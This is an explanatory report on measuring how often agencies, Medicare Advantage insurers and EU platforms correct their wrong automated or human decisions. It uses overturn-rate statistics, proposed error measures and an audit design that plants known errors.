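The agency should also recheck the 472 objections it rejected. If it finds the 12 mistakes there, it knows of 120 wrong stops among the households that objected. The share of all wrong stops that it reversed is then between 29% (108 out of 376) and 69% (108 out of 156). This range disproves a claim that the agency corrects nearly all its mistakes, but it is too wide to show whether a new letter raised the share from 45% to 55%.

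A sample of 1,600 files with 20 errors would narrow the range to about 0.8% to 1.9%. At three hours a file and 60 euros an hour, it would cost 288,000 euros, compared with 72,000 for a sample of 400. Even the smaller sample costs far more than the 13,400 euros of harm from the five errors it finds, so it fails the cost test if finding those errors is its only purpose. It is still worth paying for when the agency has to decide whether to repair the payroll match, which affects thousands of households a year. The agency can recheck 400 files each year and combine the results as long as the software and rules stay the same.

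### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they cover it. The most complete recent figures are for 2024. They come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF of data that insurers submit to the federal government. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025, but it relies on percentages collected from the largest insurers' websites.

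| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied, fully or partly in 2024 | 4.1 million of 52.8 million (7.7%) | 12% of standard, non-urgent requests |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Insurers did not have to publish this |
| Appealed denials overturned, fully or partly in 2024 | 80.7% | 67% |
| All denials reversed | About 9% | Impossible to calculate |

In 2024, patients and doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million denials. If these were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly denied another 2.9 million requests. The true number is likely to be lower because doctors probably appeal their stronger cases, and it would be zero if they appealed every wrong denial. Only rechecking a random sample of the unappealed denials could show how much lower it is.

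An overturned denial isn't always the insurer's mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document, though the patient waits for care whether or not the insurer made a mistake. If missing documents are the main cause, insurers could avoid many denials by asking for them before deciding.

A high overturn rate can even be a sign of careful review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step. In 2025, Medicaid managed care insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials, and marketplace insurers overturned 43%. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers consider appeals more carefully.

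The two columns also don't show that denials rose in 2025. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of requests, so KFF weighted the 2025 percentages by membership. This can raise the average, because insurers that require fewer approvals tend to deny a larger share of requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. If the two had equal membership, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members and 6.4% weighted by requests.

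None of these figures separates automated denials from human ones. Insurers use AI to review requests, and the median answer in 2025 came within about a day, but neither fact shows whether a person or software made a given decision. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Insurers can also currently report that they overturned 0% of appeals without saying whether anyone appealed, but federal regulators have proposed making them publish the number of requests and appeals.

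### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users appeal a decision to the platform and take it to a certified out-of-court body. Users can do this whether the platform removed their post or left up a post they reported. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them. The Commission presents these nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users, and they may be, but they don't show what share of their errors platforms corrected.

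Software makes many of the original decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). If 1% of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok made about 980,000 mistakes in six months. The Commission's appeal totals combine automated and human decisions, so we can't tell from them which kind platforms reverse more often.

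EU law comes closer to requiring an error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that platforms must publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals and describe how they calculated them. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed. Precision matters most to someone whose post was removed. But a platform that counted every unappealed removal as correct would report excellent precision however often its software was wrong, so readers need to check the method before they trust the figure. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

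The out-of-court bodies' figures also depend heavily on what they count. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions by one such body. The centre found for the user by default in 7,378 of them because the platform didn't supply the disputed content.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned after review, among those reviewed | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
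| Decisions overturned after review, among all decisions | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |
| All findings for the user, including defaults | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |

The 59% figure is the fairest of these, but most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up. When users disputed the removal of their own posts, the centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions it could review. It could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 account suspension cases, and overturned 35% of those it reviewed.

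The overturn rate for reviewed cases rose to 74% in the year from October 2025 to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This doesn't show that moderation got worse, because the two periods compared share six months and the mix of cases may have changed as the number of disputes grew to 43,000. Platforms also influence the rate by choosing which content to send the centre. Google supplied two of the more than 850 pieces of content that the centre requested. A platform would lower its overturn rate by withholding the cases it expected to lose.

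Winning doesn't guarantee a reversal either, because the bodies' decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, including some it decided without access to the content. Yet its users got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. The article's contributors work for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. The poor result for Meta is more believable because it runs against that interest.

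Appeal numbers may soon change again for a reason unrelated to the quality of decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promise to make its complaint procedures on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach. If the change works, more people will appeal, and the overturn rate could rise or fall.

### Five measures worth publishing

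| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions reversed | Divide correct reversals by all wrong decisions, including those that random rechecks imply | Reporting the overturn rate instead |
| Time to full restoration | Count from the first missed payment until the agency has put right the last effect; give the median and the slowest tenth | Stopping the clock when the file says "active", or leaving out open cases |
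| Differences between groups | Calculate the first two measures for each group | Comparing only overturn rates |
| Repeat errors | Count people who suffer the same fault again within a year of a reversal | Treating each recurrence as a new case |
| Harm left uncompensated | Add up the losses from known and estimated errors, and subtract what the agency has paid | Counting only the losses that people claimed |

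Similar overturn rates can hide large differences between groups in the share of wrong decisions reversed. Suppose 60 of the 240 wrongly stopped households need an interpreter. Households that need an interpreter make 65 objections and win 12, an overturn rate of 18.5%. The others make 515 objections and win 96, or 18.6%. Reviewers appear to treat both groups alike, yet the agency has reversed only 20% of the wrong stops among households that need an interpreter, compared with 53% among the others. A random sample of 400 files may contain only one or two wrong stops from the interpreter group, so the agency should draw extra files from that group and weight the results accordingly.

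The last measure is a rough estimate of what unreversed errors cost people. At 2,680 euros each, the 132 wrong stops that the agency never reversed add up to about 354,000 euros a year. The total could be higher, because this estimate assumes that each error ends after twelve weeks, and an error that nobody reports may last longer.

### Use reversals to repair the system

The agency should note whether each reversed decision was caused by a wrong record, a missing fact, a bad rule, the model or the official. If 70 of the 108 reversals come from payroll matches made without a date of birth, the agency should require one for every match and report the fault to the payroll register. An error in the model may call for a different threshold or new training data. Eder and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms use out-of-court decisions to clarify policies they apply inconsistently, adjust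 the thresholds of automated systems and train moderators.

But reversals show only the faults that people recognised and reported. Suppose the agency's 240 wrong stops have two causes. In 120 cases, the wages belong to someone else. The letter makes this easy to spot, and 80% of the households object. In the other 120, the model treats a seasonal worker's summer wages as permanent income. Many of these people assume the agency must be right, and only 20% object. If reviewers recognise 90% of the valid objections, they reverse about 86 stops of the first kind and 22 of the second.

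A manager who looks only at reversals will think the first fault is four times as common as the second and may not fix the second. Retraining the model could make matters worse if the developers label every stop that nobody reversed as correct, because they would then be using 98 seasonal workers whose benefit was wrongly stopped as examples of people whose benefit the model should stop.

The developers should label uncontested stops "unknown" until someone has checked them. Random rechecks provide better evidence, because about four of the five errors in the sample of 400 would probably involve seasonal workers. Each sampled file represents about 22 uncontested stops, so the developers should give it that weight when combining it with contested cases. Five errors are too few to train a model on but enough to prompt a search for other seasonal workers. The agency should keep some rechecked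 files out of the training data and use them to test the new model.

A regulator can use similar evidence to change the rules. KFF describes how Massachusetts made insurers submit prior authorisation figures for each type of service, then banned prior authorisation for a range of services, including some with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. Because the state looked at all requests and not only at appeals, it could see where prior authorisation caused delay but rarely changed the result.

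### A test for an auditor

An auditor can test the whole process by planting errors and appealing them. The organisation HateAid has already done similar testing on a small scale. It reported illegal content to large platforms and, when they refused to act, used the complaint routes in the Digital Services Act. According to Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament, platforms had removed only 57% of the reported content after HateAid exhausted every remedy. The success rate of its complaints to platforms fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. HateAid judged for itself what was illegal, and the fall could partly reflect a change in the posts it reported, so an auditor should use cases whose correct answers are beyond dispute.

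At the housing-benefit agency, the auditor could create 100 fictitious households and route any payments to an account the auditor controls. Only the auditor and one senior manager would know which households were fictitious.

| Part of the process | What the auditor does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Adds 40 files with known errors to the list of proposed stops | How many errors the officials catch |
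| Objection and review | Objects for another 40 wrongly stopped households and 20 rightly stopped ones | How many stops in each group the reviewers reverse |
| Access | Sends some objections by phone and some online, in several languages and with good and bad spelling | Whether the same facts get the same answer |
| Restoration | Follows 30 real reversals, with the households' permission | Whether the money arrived, the debt notices stopped and the credit records are correct |
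| Repair | Plants the same faults again three months later | Whether the system still makes the same mistakes |

The auditor can use the 20 correct stops to check whether reviewers examine the evidence or just agree with everyone who complains. If reviewers reverse 36 of the 40 wrong stops, their true success rate probably lies between 76% and 97%. The comparison by spelling is much weaker because each group has only 20 objections, so the auditor could detect only a large difference, such as 19 reversals against 12. The 60 trial objections would take reviewers about 180 hours, so the auditor should spread them over several months to avoid delaying real claimants.

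The auditor should plant the kinds of errors that random rechecks uncovered as well as those that people reported. Otherwise the test will leave out the seasonal workers too. Trial objections estimate *r*, the share of valid objections that reviewers recognise. The auditor still needs the random recheck to estimate *a*, the share of wrongly stopped households that object, because the auditor objects in every trial.

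The agency should publish its targets before the test. For example, it could aim for reviewers to reverse at least 85% of the planted wrong stops and for nine in ten real households to have everything restored within four weeks. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* likewise requires a declared target that does not depend on the operational counts. If the agency misses a target because of the payroll match, it should not use the match to propose stops again until it passes a repeat test.
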